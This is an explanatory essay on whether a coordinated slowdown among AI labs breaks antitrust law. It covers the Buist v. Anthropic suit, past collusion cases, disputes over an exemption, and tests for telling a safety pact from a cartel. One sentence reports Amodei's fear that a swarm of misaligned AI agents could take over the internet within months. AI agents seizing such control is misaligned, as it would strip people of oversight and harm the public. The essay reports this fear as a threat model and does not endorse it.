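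A limit on development can work much like a limit on output. Suppose four companies each release a better model every four months, then agree to wait eight months between releases. Subscribers still pay $20 a month, but they use older models for longer. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit's four plaintiffs claim this kind of harm.

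Regulators have taken action against agreements to slow down technology before. In 1969 American carmakers settled a Justice Department suit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that protects the public, whereas the AI companies say they want to slow down technology because it is dangerous.

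That difference may not help them in court. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, so its members should not bid against each other. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said Congress had decided that competition was good, and judges could not make an exception because an industry thought it was unsafe.

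The ruling conflicts with aggregative consequentialism. If a slowdown makes each $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for a year, 20 million subscribers lose $480 million in total. If preventing one death is worth $13 million, as US agencies roughly assume, the slowdown is worthwhile if it prevents 37 deaths, provided it doesn't delay cures that would save more people. But a judge applying the rule of reason considers effects on competition, and would probably not count the prevented deaths.

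Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because its worst risks fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. Competition pushes companies to give customers what they will pay for, and few customers will pay extra to protect strangers.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Musk replied, "Dario is right." Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed on the need to pace AI and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

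Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

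The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the coordination, and triple damages, which would come to $1.44 billion in the example above. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. The subscribers say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

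The case looks weakest on whether an agreement exists. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by rivals. Altman endorsed slowing down in general, but the specific promise he matched was about evaluators. OpenAI had also paused some training before Amodei's essay appeared. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, although weeks of safety work could mean joint testing rather than a limit on speed. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in the case.

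If the plaintiffs' use of the waiver request succeeds, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission in public, because rivals who colluded secretly would leave less evidence.

The plaintiffs object to companies setting the limit themselves. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

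AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The request went well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations, because it would have let companies restrict development as well as talk about it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported the administration's response in October. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

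### The arguments over an exemption

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

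Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even joint safety tests and information sharing. A company that expects to win a lawsuit might still not want to spend years fighting it. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington has "real leadership". So they accept that rivals may need to talk, but not that the companies need immunity to do so. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a 1984 law requires courts to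 judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and exempts registered ventures from triple damages.

These arguments are stronger against an exemption for talks than against one for a pause. The 1984 law doesn't generally protect companies that agree to restrict their own separate research, as a binding pause would require. The companies may therefore need new legal protection for a pause, even if they don't deserve it.

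Doctorow suspects that the companies want a moratorium to rescue them from ruinous competition. Suppose a company has $30 billion in sales but spends $22 billion running its models and another $15 billion developing the next one, so it loses $7 billion. If every company agrees to a pause, and this company's development spending falls to $3 billion while its sales hold up, it makes a $5 billion profit.

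Doctorow points out that technology companies have colluded before. His best example is a set of agreements not to recruit each other's engineers. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over them. He also cites "Jedi Blue", an advertising deal between Google and Facebook, but a US judge dismissed the collusion claim about that deal in 2022. This history justifies suspicion of Google, though it isn't evidence of a plot to slow AI. Doctorow also predicted that a government that accepted the danger of superintelligence would have to exempt the companies from antitrust law, but the Trump administration's response suggests otherwise.

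In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but sees a different commercial benefit. Anthropic is ahead and has reported two profitable quarters (Doctorow disputes the accounting), and Karpf argues that each part of Amodei's plan would help the company. A pause could rescue a company that is losing money and preserve the lead of one that is ahead, so Karpf and Doctorow could both be right about different companies.

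Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected a panel's views without attributing them to individuals. The most common position was that companies don't need an exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One expert wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to prevent the risks. Another supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope". A third feared that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, companies would soon cite other social goals too.

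One panellist warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competitors. In 1980, for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of America's main electrical safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and they won the vote by 394 to 390. The plastic might have been a fire risk, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel-pipe maker because of how it had won the vote.

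### Private, supervised and public limits

A slowdown could take three main forms.

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who can check it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The companies | The companies, or auditors they choose | Members save on development and may keep their market positions |
| Supervised agreement | The companies, with official approval | Officials and approved auditors | Members, though officials can attach conditions |
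| Public mandate | Legislators or a regulator | Inspectors with legal powers | Depends on the rules, which large companies may help to write |

Felstead discusses a private scheme, designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but rivals are unlikely to follow. A formal agreement is more effective but much riskier, because the promises and checks that help companies trust each other are also evidence of a conspiracy. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

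Karpf doubts that auditors could restrain the companies without government backing. He notes that Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the law requires it. An evaluator paid far less than the Anthropic employees they work beside may soon apply to join them. If the companies matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the companies for their income. Anthropic has promised its evaluators the right to publish what they find, which should help, but the company could withdraw their access.

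Officials could supervise an agreement in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. The department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Felstead, writing in Lawfare in March, suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. But that exemption doesn't let companies agree to stop making something.

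The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a closer model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Under a similar arrangement for AI, companies could still face antitrust claims abroad. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004.

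A legal requirement to slow down largely avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls an act of Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Karpf also wants the government to force companies to comply, and the *Buist* plaintiffs accept regulation. People who disagree about the companies' motives can therefore support the same law, as long as the companies don't write it. They disagree more about what to do until Congress acts.

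Officials can also act without Congress, as the NSA did when it asked for a halt to cryptography research. Companies that each accept an official request haven't necessarily agreed with one another. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that an agreement doesn't become legal because officials know about it and tacitly approve. Because the NSA acted in secret, the public couldn't see who set the limit or whether anyone was checking it.

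### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

What companies do with the money a pause saves them is a better test than their sincerity or their profits. The engineers in the 1978 case may have sincerely feared unsafe buildings, and any pause that cuts spending can raise profits. If the company in the earlier example put the $12 billion it saved into safety research and kept its prices the same, it would be back to losing $7 billion, so a company that wanted a financial rescue would have little reason to accept those terms.

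The agreement's wording would also help distinguish a safety measure from a cartel. A genuine safety agreement would limit dangerous training from the time a model failed a published test until developers had dealt with the danger, and would leave prices, customers and hiring alone. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, proposes asking whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. Any real pause would suppress some innovation, so the other three signs would be better evidence of a cartel.

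Doctorow expects the companies to seek a ban on Chinese open-weight models as well as a truce among themselves. The restrictions they sought on other developers would be especially useful evidence about his explanation. A request to ban models much weaker than the ones they kept selling would support it, while rules that applied the same danger tests to every developer would count against it.

The companies' response to a law with the same limits could be the clearest evidence. A company that only wanted everyone to slow down should prefer the law, which would bind rivals outside the agreement and remove most of the legal risk. A company that supported the private agreement but lobbied against the law would have to explain why. Anthropic could reasonably fear an administration that has already punished it for its safety rules, but it could still accept the limits and ask for an independent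 regulator or a right of appeal.
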